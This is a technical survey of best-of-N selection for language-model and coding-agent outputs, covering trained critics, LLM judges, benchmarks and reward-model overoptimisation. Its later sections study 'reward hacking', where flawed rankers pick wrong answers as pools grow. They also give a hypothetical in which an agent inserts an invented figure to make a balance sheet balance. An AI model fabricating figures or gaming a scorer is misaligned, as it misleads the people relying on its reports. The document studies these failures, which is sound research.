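Wang, Chen and colleagues trained their ranker, which they call a critic, on about 152,000 segments of work by the coding agent OpenHands. Each segment starts with a user's request and ends when the agent declares the job finished. Tests seldom exist for such work, so the researchers measured the outcome by code survival, the share of the lines written in a segment that remain in the final merged code. Only 4% of the segments had a code survival label.

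To learn from agent trajectory segments with no known outcome, researchers wrote a list of 24 features, such as insufficient testing, loops of failed actions, and a user asking to undo the work. They used OpenAI's o3 to label which features appeared in each segment, without showing it the outcome. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict o3's labels and, where known, the outcome.

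The rubric is used only in training. At selection time, the critic reads the trajectory and predicts the probability of success in about a second, without marks from o3, which took 17 seconds per segment, or a reply from the user. Nobody has to write criteria for the task either, so this counts as rubric-free selection, although the rubric influenced what the critic learned.

The main test used eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified problem, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. It covered the 148 problems on which some attempts passed and others failed, so the oracle scores 100%.

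| Critic's training | AUC | Best of 8 | Gain over random | Reported gain with early stopping | Attempts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random pick) | 0.50 | 57.9% | – | – | 8 |
| Benchmark trajectories only | 0.59 | 45.6% | −12.3 | +12.9 | 5.12 |
| Code survival only | 0.62 | 63.6% | +5.7 | +19.1 | 1.76 |
| Code survival and rubric | 0.62 | 73.8% | +15.9 | +17.7 | 1.35 |
| The same, predicting the exact fraction that survives | 0.62 | 45.6% | −12.3 | +12.8 | 4.80 |

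The rubric-trained critic recovered 38% of the possible gain, and the critic trained on outcomes alone recovered 14%. The difference is about 15 problems, or at least 1.6 standard errors. The 15.9-point gain comes to 4.7 points over all 500 problems. Three critics had the same AUC of 0.62, yet one chose much better than chance and another much worse. Those two differed only in that the better one counted a segment as a success only if all its code survived, while the worse one predicted the exact fraction that survived.

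Results for each worker suggest a reason. When choosing among four attempts by a single worker, the rubric-trained critic beat a random pick by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. The critic trained only on outcomes beat a random pick by 7.0 points for Sonnet but did 8.1 points worse than one for Opus. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the rubric-trained critic learned signs of failure that apply to both workers, while the outcome-trained critic came to rely on Sonnet's habits.

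Much of the large gain in the mixed pool may come from choosing between the workers rather than between attempts by the same worker. The critic that predicted exact fractions did slightly better than random choice within each worker's attempts (by 1.8 and 0.4 points), but 12.3 points worse when the pool contained both workers' attempts, almost certainly because it picked the weaker worker's attempts more often. If it nearly always picked them, the weaker worker's success rate on these problems would be about 46% and the stronger worker's about 70%, since the two average 57.9%. Always taking the stronger worker's attempt would then come within four points of the rubric-trained critic. This is an inference from published averages, but a team with a single worker should expect gains closer to 3 or 4 points than to 16, even on problems where selection can make a difference.

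Early stopping avoids unneeded attempts. The agent makes up to eight attempts, one at a time, and the supervisor accepts the first that scores above 0.5. The rubric-trained critic used 1.35 attempts on average, 83% fewer than eight, for a reported gain of 17.7 points. The critic trained on outcomes alone gained slightly more, 19.1 points, but used 1.76 attempts, so the rubric's advantage here was fewer attempts rather than better quality.

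The size of these gains is doubtful. Every critic in the table gained at least 12.8 points from early stopping, including the two that chose far worse than chance from the full set of eight. A critic could be good at rejecting bad attempts but poor at ranking the rest, but such a large reversal is hard to explain if both columns use the same random baseline. The reduction in attempts doesn't depend on that baseline.

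## General-purpose judges choosing among ten answers

A supervisor without a ranker trained on agents' attempts can use a general-purpose judge, a model tuned to compare answers of all kinds but not adapted to the particular worker. Zhou and colleagues used their JETTS benchmark to measure how well ten such judges choose among ten answers to the same question. The two best, each with 70 billion parameters, achieved about 31% of the possible gain over a random pick. The smaller judges did at most slightly better than the single answer a worker gives without selection, and some did worse.

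### Counting from the greedy answer

The answers came from eight workers of 6.7 to 72 billion parameters. Three of the eight test sets cover mathematics, three cover programming and two cover following instructions. For each question the worker wrote one greedy answer and nine sampled ones, and the judge chose among all ten. Zhou and colleagues score the choices by normalised helpfulness:

h = (judge's choice − greedy) / (oracle − greedy).

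Each term is an average over a test set. A judge that always returns the greedy answer has an h of 0, and an oracle has an h of 1. Random selection has an average h of −0.193 because nine of the ten answers are samples, in which the worker sometimes picks an unlikely word, and one wrong digit can make a whole solution wrong. The tenth is the greedy answer, with an h of 0, so the nine samples average about −0.21.

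Llama 3.1 8B, for example, solved 85.7% of the GSM8K problems with its greedy answers. A random pick solved 82.1%, the oracle 96.4%, and the best judge, SFR-Judge 70B, 93.7%. The judge's h is therefore 8.0/10.8, or 0.75. Its recovered share, which is measured from the random pick rather than the greedy answers, is 11.6/14.4, or 81%. The last column below applies the same conversion, (h + 0.193)/1.193, to the benchmark's averages. The results are approximate because each h is already an average over many workers and test sets.

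| Ranker | Normalised helpfulness | Approximate recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 31% |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 31% |
| Best reward model | 0.113 | 26% |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 | 24% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 19% |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 19% |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 | 17% |
| Greedy answer | 0.000 | 16% |
| OffsetBias 8B | −0.020 | 15% |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | −0.079 | 10% |
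| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | 7% |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | 4% |
| Random pick | −0.193 | 0% |

Every judge beat random selection, but four of the ten judges did worse than the greedy answer, which requires generating only one answer instead of ten and needs no judge. Whether a judge appears to help can therefore depend on the baseline. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 142 with its greedy answers, and a random pick from its ten answers would have solved about 134. SFR-Judge 70B chose a correct program for 138, about four more than random selection and four fewer than the greedy answers. The oracle would have solved 154.

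### Judge size and worker size

Zhou and colleagues plotted helpfulness against the ratio of the judge's parameter count to the worker's, to see when a judge is strong enough for its worker. In mathematics, helpfulness rose clearly with the ratio, and judges about a tenth of the worker's size chose worse answers on average than greedy decoding produced. In instruction following, judges of every relative size helped, and larger ones helped only a little more. In programming, helpfulness was negative at every ratio.

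The ratio itself may not matter, since the highest ratios all come from the largest judges. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, SFR-Judge 8B had an h of 0.18 whether it chose for Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.1 70B. SFR-Judge 70B had an h of 0.42 for the 8B worker and 0.33 for the 70B worker. For those two workers, replacing the judge changed h more than replacing the worker did.

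The gain in instruction following came from only one of the two test sets, AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo decides which answers are good. Judges did not help on IFEval, where code checks whether an answer obeyed instructions such as a word limit. Some of the gain may therefore reflect preferences the judges share with GPT-4 Turbo. Newer judges still have difficulty with strict instructions. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), 22 judge models ranked several answers by how well they followed instructions. The rankings by Gemini 3 Flash had an average Kendall correlation of 0.513 with the correct order, which would mean about 76% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties.

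The judges' training data probably explains much of the pattern across tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, prompted as a judge but not trained as one, did about as well as the greedy baseline. Trained judges of the same size did much better in instruction following and somewhat better in mathematics, but worse in programming, sometimes considerably. Adding criteria for mathematics or code to the prompt, such as putting correctness before readability, did not close the gap.

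### Majority vote as a rival

In mathematics, choosing by majority vote takes less compute than using a judge. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with majority vote and with two sizes of the same judge.

| Problems and worker | Greedy | Majority vote | SFR-Judge 8B | SFR-Judge 70B | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math 7B | 81.0 | 87.5 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 85.7 | 90.8 | 89.1 | 93.7 | 96.4 |
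| MATH, DeepSeek-Math 7B | 18.7 | 25.7 | 23.6 | 29.7 | 47.2 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7 | 33.1 | 30.0 | 36.7 | 53.5 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 32B | 57.1 | 62.6 | 59.1 | 64.1 | 78.2 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 70B | 43.8 | 52.5 | 48.1 | 51.8 | 68.4 |

The small judge did worse than majority vote in every row. The large one beat majority vote with the workers of up to 32 billion parameters but did worse with Llama 3.1 70B. Across the whole benchmark, no judge reliably beat majority vote. On GSM8K, only two 70-billion-parameter judges improved on it by a worthwhile amount, and only for fairly weak workers.

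A judge that compares two solutions at a time has no information about how many of the ten reached the same number. If seven did, that is strong evidence that their answer is right, provided that wrong solutions go wrong in different ways. Counting answers also takes almost no compute, whereas the judges made 90 comparisons for each question. A developer who wants to show that a judge is useful in mathematics should compare its accuracy with that of choosing the most common answer.

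### Comparisons, ratings and ties

The 90 comparisons come from a round-robin of 45 pairs, with each pair judged in both orders. If the verdict changed with the order, each answer earned half a point. The other protocol needed only ten calls, one to rate each answer from 1 to 5. Comparing answers led to better choices than rating them on every test set except MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, where both methods did worse than greedy decoding.

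Lenient marking explains much of the difference. Judges gave a 4 or a 5 to a large share of the answers, and the most lenient gave all ten the same score. If three answers tie for first place and two of them are correct, the ratings can't help the supervisor choose among them, so it has a two-in-three chance of returning a correct one. Zhou and colleagues calculated that tie-breaking could produce results ranging from nearly as good as the oracle's to extremely poor. Themis can only give ratings, so its last place in the benchmark partly reflects the protocol.

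Landesberg found that GPT-5 could often pick the better of two answers that it had rated equally. When he asked it directly which answer was better in each of 7,000 pairs it had already rated, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the recovered share for a choice between two rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 pairs, one answer was better but the ratings were tied. GPT-5 now almost always picked an answer in these pairs, and 78.5% of its picks were right. The 7,000 pairs included 500 with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised both recovered shares.

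In a stricter test, Landesberg ran full round-robins over four answers and counted the tokens used. Comparisons chose worse than ratings, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a small pilot with GPT-5. Comparison is still the better first choice given the results from JETTS and the 7,000 pairs, but a supervisor should try both methods on its own candidates before paying several times as much for comparison.

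### Position bias and circular preferences

When a judge compares answers in pairs, its verdict can depend on which answer comes first, and its preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Rating each answer separately avoids both faults. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They gave a judge answers from three models to the same instruction and counted how often its preferences were circular or it otherwise contradicted itself. GPT-4-Turbo did so on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in strength and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%, regardless of the gap in strength. Choosing at random for each pair would produce circular preferences 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent than chance.

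Position bias caused many of these contradictions. Swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences for more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo still produced some circular preferences on instructions where swapping changed none of its three preferences. Xu and colleagues attribute these to unstated criteria that shift from pair to pair. For example, a judge might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for detail.

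Circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, do the most harm in a knockout because the winner depends on which candidates meet first. C wins if A and B meet first, but A wins if B and C do. In a round-robin, each of the three gets one point from its matches with the other two, and their results against the remaining candidates separate them. Best-of-N is especially prone to circular preferences because attempts by one worker tend to be close in quality, and GPT-4-Turbo's judgments contradicted each other most when candidates were close.

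Xu and colleagues tested several repairs:

- **Judging in both orders** and averaging the two preferences reduced GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by 17% to 44%, compared with a random order. It didn't help GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose averaged preferences mostly ended up near a tie.
- **A checklist** in the prompt reduced contradictions slightly.
- **Step-by-step reasoning** reduced position bias but led to more circles.
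- **Permission to declare a tie** made both faults worse.
- **A round-robin with Bradley–Terry scores** gave a ranking of 20 models closer to that of human voters, raising the rank correlation from 95.0% to 96.4%.

For choosing an answer, the last repair adds little to what JETTS already does. When every candidate meets every other equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank them in the same order as their points. The scores are more useful when some matches are missing. Xu and colleagues also propose SWIM, a tournament that needs fewer comparisons. It places each new candidate by matching it against opponents of similar strength, in a process similar to binary search. Placing sixteen candidates one after another would take about 49 comparisons, against 120 for a round-robin that judges each pair in only one order. They tested SWIM on ranking models, so its value for ranking answers to one question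 is unknown.

### RewardBench and its successor

Running a selection experiment for every available judge takes a lot of compute, so developers often look at a benchmark score instead. They usually used RewardBench, in which a judge must pick the better of two answers. Skywork-Critic 8B scores only about 4 points below the 70-billion-parameter version on RewardBench, but the larger version was more than four times as helpful in JETTS. Zhou and colleagues point out that the two answers in a RewardBench pair come from different models, so a judge can often pick the right one by its formatting or style. There are few such clues when all ten answers come from one worker.

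Landesberg shows how much easy pairs can inflate a judge's measured performance. When he added the deliberately unhelpful answers to his main test, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and true quality rose from 0.47 to 0.82, and the recovered share rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at the difficult choices.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench, and models scored about 20 points lower on it. In most of the test, the ranker has to find the one right answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the questions are previously unpublished ones from real users. To check whether the scores predict how well a model selects answers, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers by one 8-billion-parameter worker, on seven test sets. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average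 result of each model's choices. The correlation was weaker on IFEval and on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

This is good evidence that RewardBench 2 separates strong rankers from weak ones. It is less useful for choosing between two strong rankers, because the 113 models covered a wide range, which makes a high correlation easier to get. All the answers also came from a single small worker. The benchmark was a much worse guide to training. Among 17 reward models used to train a worker, those with decent and good scores led to nearly the same result, and high scorers built on a different base model from the worker's often did poorly. That fits the proof by Razin and colleagues that the order in which a reward model ranks answers is all that matters in selection but not in training.

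The link also weakens when quality depends on the person asking. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared reward models' benchmark rankings with their rankings in best-of-N for individual users' preferences. The rank correlation was 0.26 for its own benchmark and 0.09 for two older ones. All the published coefficients are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six models were compared. With six models, even 0.26 could easily arise by chance, so the result gives some reason to doubt that 0.87 holds everywhere but supports little beyond that.

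Model size has become a poorer guide to a judge's accuracy than JETTS suggests. Skywork-Reward-V2, with 8 billion parameters, led RewardBench 2 at 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5% and a 70-billion-parameter reward model at 76.5%. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) reports that its 20-billion-parameter judge matched GPT-5 at finding faulty steps in mathematical solutions and beat a specialised 72-billion-parameter model. Better training data can evidently make up for a large difference in size, at least on benchmarks.

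### Current workers and judges

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) repeated much of the comparison with stronger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each wrote eight answers per question. The judges were smaller models from the same families, with Gemini 2.5 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and GPT-5-mini judging GPT-5.2's. In the simplest version, the judge saw two answers and was asked "which solution is better?", and the winner advanced in a knockout tournament. A second version took five votes per match.

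The other judges used written criteria, split across five prompts that each covered one aspect of a good answer, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge. The same aspects applied to a whole field of questions, so this still counts as selection without a task-specific rubric under the definition used here. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two competition mathematics sets, AIME and HMMT, and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge.

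| Way of choosing from eight | Gemini 3.1 Pro: AIME | HMMT | HLE | GPT-5.2: AIME | HMMT | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 96.7 | 50.5 | 48.0 | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 |
| Reward model (8B) | 97.3 | 50.5 | 43.3 | 68.0 | 30.1 | 11.7 |
| Comparisons, no criteria, one vote | 94.7 | 47.3 | 42.7 | 66.7 | 28.0 | 10.3 |
| Comparisons, no criteria, five votes | 95.3 | 49.5 | 43.3 | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 |
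| Five aspects, approve or reject | 96.7 | 50.5 | 46.3 | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 |
| Five aspects, comparisons | 98.0 | 54.8 | 49.7 | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 |

Majority vote is still hard for a judge without criteria to beat. With five votes per match, the plain judge did worse than majority vote on all three sets for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For GPT-5.2 it did better by five problems on AIME and four on HMMT. The finding that a small judge adds little to a strong worker's mathematics holds for the plain judge, though more clearly for Gemini than for GPT-5.2. It no longer holds once the judge has written aspects to compare by, at least for GPT-5.2, whose AIME score rose from 66.0% under majority vote to 82.7%. GPT-5.2's low scores suggest that it ran with little reasoning, which would have left more room for improvement.

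With the same five aspects, comparing answers worked better than approving each one separately for every worker and test set that Guan and Du tried. But the criteria mattered more than the format, since aspects without comparisons did better than comparisons without aspects on all six test sets in the table.

Part of that advantage may come from the instructions rather than the aspects. Each aspect prompt also included instructions on how to check, such as working step by step or looking for mistakes, while the plain prompt included only a request for a verdict. A fairer baseline would include the same checking instructions without naming any aspect. The differences for Gemini are also small. The aspect judge's lead over the plain judge is four of the 150 AIME problems and five of the 93 HMMT problems. For GPT-5.2, the lead on AIME is 20 problems.

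The 8-billion-parameter reward model, which led RewardBench 2, did about as well as the plain judge with five votes. Across these sets and two chess tasks, it did better in six of ten comparisons, worse in three and the same in one. It scored each of the eight answers once, while the judge made 70 calls (seven matches, with five votes in each of two orders). A supervisor with no criteria to offer gains little by using the judge instead.

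The aspect judges still contradicted themselves on 2% to 11% of triples, about as often as GPT-4-Turbo. Redrawing the knockout brackets at random changed the scores little, because most problems had several correct answers to choose from, and if a bad draw eliminated one, another could still win. The draw matters more when only one attempt in eight succeeds.

### From answers to agents' attempts

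Some of these results should apply to agents with little change. The attempts at one task also come from a single worker, so they resemble each other more than the pairs in most benchmarks do. The supervisor's choice still has to be better than a single attempt, and the supervisor can rarely use majority vote.

The poor results in programming from JETTS generalize less well. Raghavendra and colleagues found that GPT-5, a much stronger judge than those in JETTS, chose well among code patches without a rubric. But they measured its gains against a random pick, and the gains might be smaller against a greedy attempt.

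The number of tokens required limits the use of comparisons. The coding sessions in the OpenHands study averaged 38,000 tokens, so comparing every pair among ten sessions in both orders would take 90 prompts of about 76,000 tokens each, or 6.8 million tokens. Rating each session once would take 380,000. A knockout tournament that compares each matched pair in both orders would take 18 prompts, or about 1.4 million tokens.

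Accuracy on pairs of attempts also overstates how often a judge will find the one good attempt in a larger pool. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges for research agents were less accurate at picking a verified run from among four to seven flawed ones than at preferring it to one flawed run. Some of that decline occurs because each additional flawed run gives the judge another chance to err. A judge that is right on 90% of pairs, with independent errors, would rank the good run above all four rivals 66% of the time and above all seven 48% of the time.

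## What more samples do when the ranking model is imperfect

Each extra attempt makes it more likely that the pool contains a good one, but it also gives the ranker another chance to err. More attempts never lower expected quality if the ranker is perfect. If it is flawed, quality can rise at first and then fall as the pool grows, even while the score of the chosen output keeps rising, an effect called overoptimisation. Researchers have mostly studied this effect with hundreds or thousands of samples per task, far more than the 4 to 16 attempts that are usual for agents.

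### A reward model in place of human judges

The standard experiment comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Seeing selection go wrong requires knowing the true quality of many outputs, and paying people to judge them all would cost too much. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A proxy then chose the best of N new answers from a worker, and the gold model graded the choice.

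As N grew, the chosen answer's gold score rose and then fell, while its proxy score kept rising. A supervisor with only the proxy scores would have seen no sign of the decline.

The gold model always labeled the answer it scored higher as the better one, so the proxies were trained on cleaner labels than human judges would provide. With noisier labels, the decline might well begin sooner.

### Measuring how hard best-of-N selects

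Gao and colleagues plotted quality against a measure of how far selection shifts the worker's output. Suppose a draft scores higher than a fraction u of everything the worker might write. Keeping the best of N makes such a draft N·u^(N−1) times as likely to reach the user as it would be without selection. With 16 drafts, a draft at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, and a median draft becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The average logarithm of this factor over the chosen drafts is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It works out as

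D = log N − (N−1)/N.

For N = 16, the natural logarithm is 2.77 and the fraction is 0.94, so D is about 1.84. The formula assumes that no two drafts tie. It doesn't depend on the ranker, so a good ranker and a bad one shift the output equally far, though in different directions.

Writing d for the square root of D, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score over a single draft follows

gain = d(α − βd).

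Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value. They chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt and report that it accurately predicted the results of a run with up to 60,000.

The table applies the formula to two invented rankers. Both have an α of 1, but the second has twice the β of the first.

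| Drafts (N) | D | d | Gain, β = 0.25 | Gain, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 1.96 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 | −0.52 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 | −1.84 |

The first ranker's gain peaks at about 150 drafts, but reaches 90% of that peak with 16. The second ranker's gain peaks at about 6 drafts, and by 1,000 its choices are worse than a random pick. Doubling β halves the d at which the gain peaks. Because N grows roughly as the exponential of d squared, this cuts the best number of drafts from about 150 to about 6.

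### Larger proxies and more training data

In the experiment, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and larger proxies generally led to better choices. More training data also improved the choices and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't help.

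The size of the worker mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter worker gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A team that moves to a stronger worker of the same kind therefore has no obvious reason to expect overoptimisation at a much smaller N.

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used in training, their theory says that the achievable gain grows in proportion to

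√min(log M, D).

Adding drafts raises the gain while D is smaller than log M. Once log M is smaller, more drafts can't help without more comparisons. Adding comparisons raises the ceiling on the gain slowly, since going from 1,000 to a million doubles log M but raises the ceiling by only 41%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and had each choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Each proxy's best gain across all N followed the predicted curve closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm of M fitted that proxy almost as well, at 0.990. The square root fitted clearly better in the tests only for the two larger proxies. Both curves flatten quickly, so a team deciding how much data to collect would make much the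 same choice with either.

These gains assume that the supervisor stops at the best N, which Aouad and colleagues could find because they had the gold scores. A supervisor without gold scores has to guess N and will usually do somewhat worse.

The exact form of the upper limit, σ√(2·min(D, log(1 + 2pM))), also shows roughly when training data become the constraint. Here σ is the spread in true quality and p is the share of the compared answers that is relevant to the new prompt. With 16 drafts, log(1 + 2pM) is less than D only if there are fewer than about three relevant comparisons. With that many drafts, a ranker trained on anything similar to the task should have room to improve on a random pick, though the limit doesn't guarantee that it will.

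### Why a perfect ranker is safe and a 98% accurate one may not be

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-N. Such a model ranks every pair of drafts in the true order, so the draft with the highest score is also the best in the pool. Adding a draft either leaves the choice unchanged or replaces it with something better, so expected quality can't fall as N grows.

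Ranking errors don't always stop more samples from helping. Under the Gaussian gain formula, a higher score still means a better draft on average, however noisy the ranker is. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise can't explain the decline in quality they saw. Quality declines only if the errors are worse among the highest scores.

In the quarterly report example, even rare errors of this kind matter. Suppose draft quality has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the ranker orders nearly all the drafts correctly. In one draft in a hundred, however, the agent inserts an invented figure to make the balance sheet balance. Such a draft has a true quality of 0.20, but the ranker scores it highest because every total agrees.

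This ranker orders about 98% of pairs correctly. A single draft averages 0.60, and the draft it picks from eight averages 0.70. With 16 drafts, there is a 15% chance that at least one contains an invented figure, and the average for the chosen draft falls to 0.69. With 100 drafts, that chance rises to 63% and the average falls to 0.44, although the best draft without an invented figure would average 0.85.

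### Right and wrong answers competing for the top score

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives a general theory of this kind of failure for tasks whose answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer outscores every wrong one. If a worker is right with probability p, a pool of N answers contains about pN right ones and (1−p)N wrong ones. In a large pool, the outcome depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions, meaning how often right and wrong answers each get exceptionally high scores.

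With two answers, selection matters only if one is right and the other wrong. If the ranker puts the right one first with probability q, adding the second answer changes the success rate p by p(1−p)(2q−1), which is positive whenever q exceeds one half. A ranker can improve the success rate with two answers and still fail in a large pool, or the reverse, which gives four phases. The last two columns apply when both sets of scores are normally distributed.

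| Phase | From one answer to two | With very many answers | Average score of right answers | Spread of right answers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | better | always right | higher | wider |
| Delayed improvement | worse | always right | lower | wider |
| Reward hacking | better | always wrong | higher | narrower |
| Steady decline | worse | always wrong | lower | narrower |

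The spread of scores decides the outcome in large pools because the highest of n normal scores lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. That factor grows without limit, so it eventually outweighs any fixed difference between the means. Yano and colleagues call the phase in which accuracy first rises and then falls "reward hacking".

Suppose half of a worker's answers are right. The right answers have a mean score of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong ones have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Numerical integration gives these approximate success rates.

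| Answers (N) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer is right | 50% | 65% | 76% | 76% | 69% | 51% |

This happens because, above a certain score, higher-scoring answers are less likely to be right. Answers that score 7.7 are the most likely to be right, at about 79%. Only 15% of those that score 11 are right, because wrong answers vary more in score and so produce most of the extreme scores. The top score is usually near 7.6 in a pool of eight answers and near 9.7 in a pool of 1,000, and answers that score 9.7 are right only a little more than half the time.

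Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point by setting the two expected maxima equal, which gives

n* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

In the example, n* is exp(1.5² / (2 × 0.5²)), or about 90, but accuracy peaks much earlier, at around 8 to 16. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale for the crossover rather than the exact best N, although they report that it agreed well with the best N in their simulations.

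The theory also shows that even in the steady-improvement phase, a ranker's error falls slowly as N grows. An oracle fails only if all N answers are wrong, so its error is (1−p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. If scores are normally distributed and vary more among right answers than wrong ones, an imperfect ranker's error shrinks roughly as N to the power −(r² − 1), where r is the standard deviation of the right answers' scores divided by that of the wrong answers' scores. If r is 1.2, ten times as many answers cut the error by a factor of only about 2.8, ignoring slower-changing terms. If the spreads are equal, the error shrinks more slowly than any negative power of N.

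### What happened with real reward models

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 combinations of a problem and a worker, in mathematics and programming, using six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each combination. They report average scores for 18 pairings of reward model and dataset. Right answers had the higher mean score in all 18, and wrong answers had the wider spread in 16. Under the normal-distribution theory, accuracy in those 16 should eventually fall as more answers are sampled.

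Overall accuracy nevertheless kept rising as the number of answers grew to 8,192. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for two rankers with 8 billion parameters, a Skywork model and the reward model that Malik and colleagues released with RewardBench 2. The rows marked "declining" cover only the cases in which Yano and colleagues found reward hacking.

| Ranker and problems | N = 32 | N = 256 | N = 1,024 | N = 8,192 | N = 8,192, early stopping |
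|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, all | 33.5 | 36.4 | 37.9 | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Skywork, declining | 15.7 | 16.2 | 15.3 | 4.9 | 8.6 |
| RewardBench 2 model, all | 31.5 | 33.0 | 33.7 | 34.3 | 35.0 |
| RewardBench 2 model, declining | 19.0 | 18.0 | 16.4 | 5.7 | 11.6 |

Accuracy drops sharply in the declining rows, but Yano and colleagues picked those cases because accuracy fell in them. Across all problems, improvements in other cases more than made up for the loss, though the overall gains were small for the number of extra answers. The RewardBench 2 model needed 256 times as many answers to go from 31.5% to 34.3%.

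The shape of the score distributions may explain why the predicted decline didn't show up overall. On GSM8K, nearly all the distributions had a long tail of low scores, so some of the wider spread among wrong answers came from answers scored too low to be selected. A warning based on overall spread can therefore come too early when a ranker scores wrong answers erratically but seldom very highly.

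### Stopping sooner

The simplest remedy is a smaller N, which also costs less. Yano and colleagues propose a rule that chooses when to stop sampling for each problem without knowing the correct answers. As the scores come in, the supervisor fits two overlapping normal distributions to them and assumes the group with the higher mean contains the right answers. If the lower group has the wider spread, the supervisor calculates n* and stops sampling once the pool reaches that size.

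With a planned limit of 8,192 answers, the rule saved 28% of the computation for the Skywork model and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. For the RewardBench 2 model, it saved 32% and raised accuracy by 0.7 points. In the cases where accuracy declined, the rule recovered only part of the loss (see the last column of the table).

On about 11% of problems, wrong answers had a higher mean than correct ones, contrary to the assumption. Stopping early would seldom do harm on these problems, because accuracy would later have recovered on only 1.4% of all problems.

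The rule doesn't help a supervisor with 16 attempts, because it never stops before 32. Yano and colleagues set that minimum because their approximation is still off by 3 to 4 percent at 32. Fitting two distributions to a dozen scores would also be unreliable.

### Preferring typical drafts

A supervisor can instead keep the full pool and weaken the ranker's influence. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, add a bonus for drafts that resemble the others:

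new score = ranker's score + w × average similarity to the pool.

When w is zero, this is ordinary best-of-N. If w is very large, the ranker no longer matters and the supervisor keeps the most typical draft, much as the self-consistency selector did for code patches. In between, an unusual draft needs an exceptionally high score to win. The bonus would probably have helped the supervisor avoid the report with the invented figure if that draft looked unusual, but it would also put a draft at a disadvantage for being the only one of eight to treat an intercompany loan correctly.

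Jinnai and colleagues tested the method with up to 128 answers per prompt and three weak rankers, whose rank correlation with the gold model was only 0.32 to 0.40. It did better than ordinary best-of-N in most settings. The best w ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the ranker and the data, so a team has to tune it on examples of known quality, though about ten were enough. The number of similarity calculations grows with the square of N. This is a burden at 128 answers, but 16 answers make only 120 pairs, which a small embedding model can handle easily.

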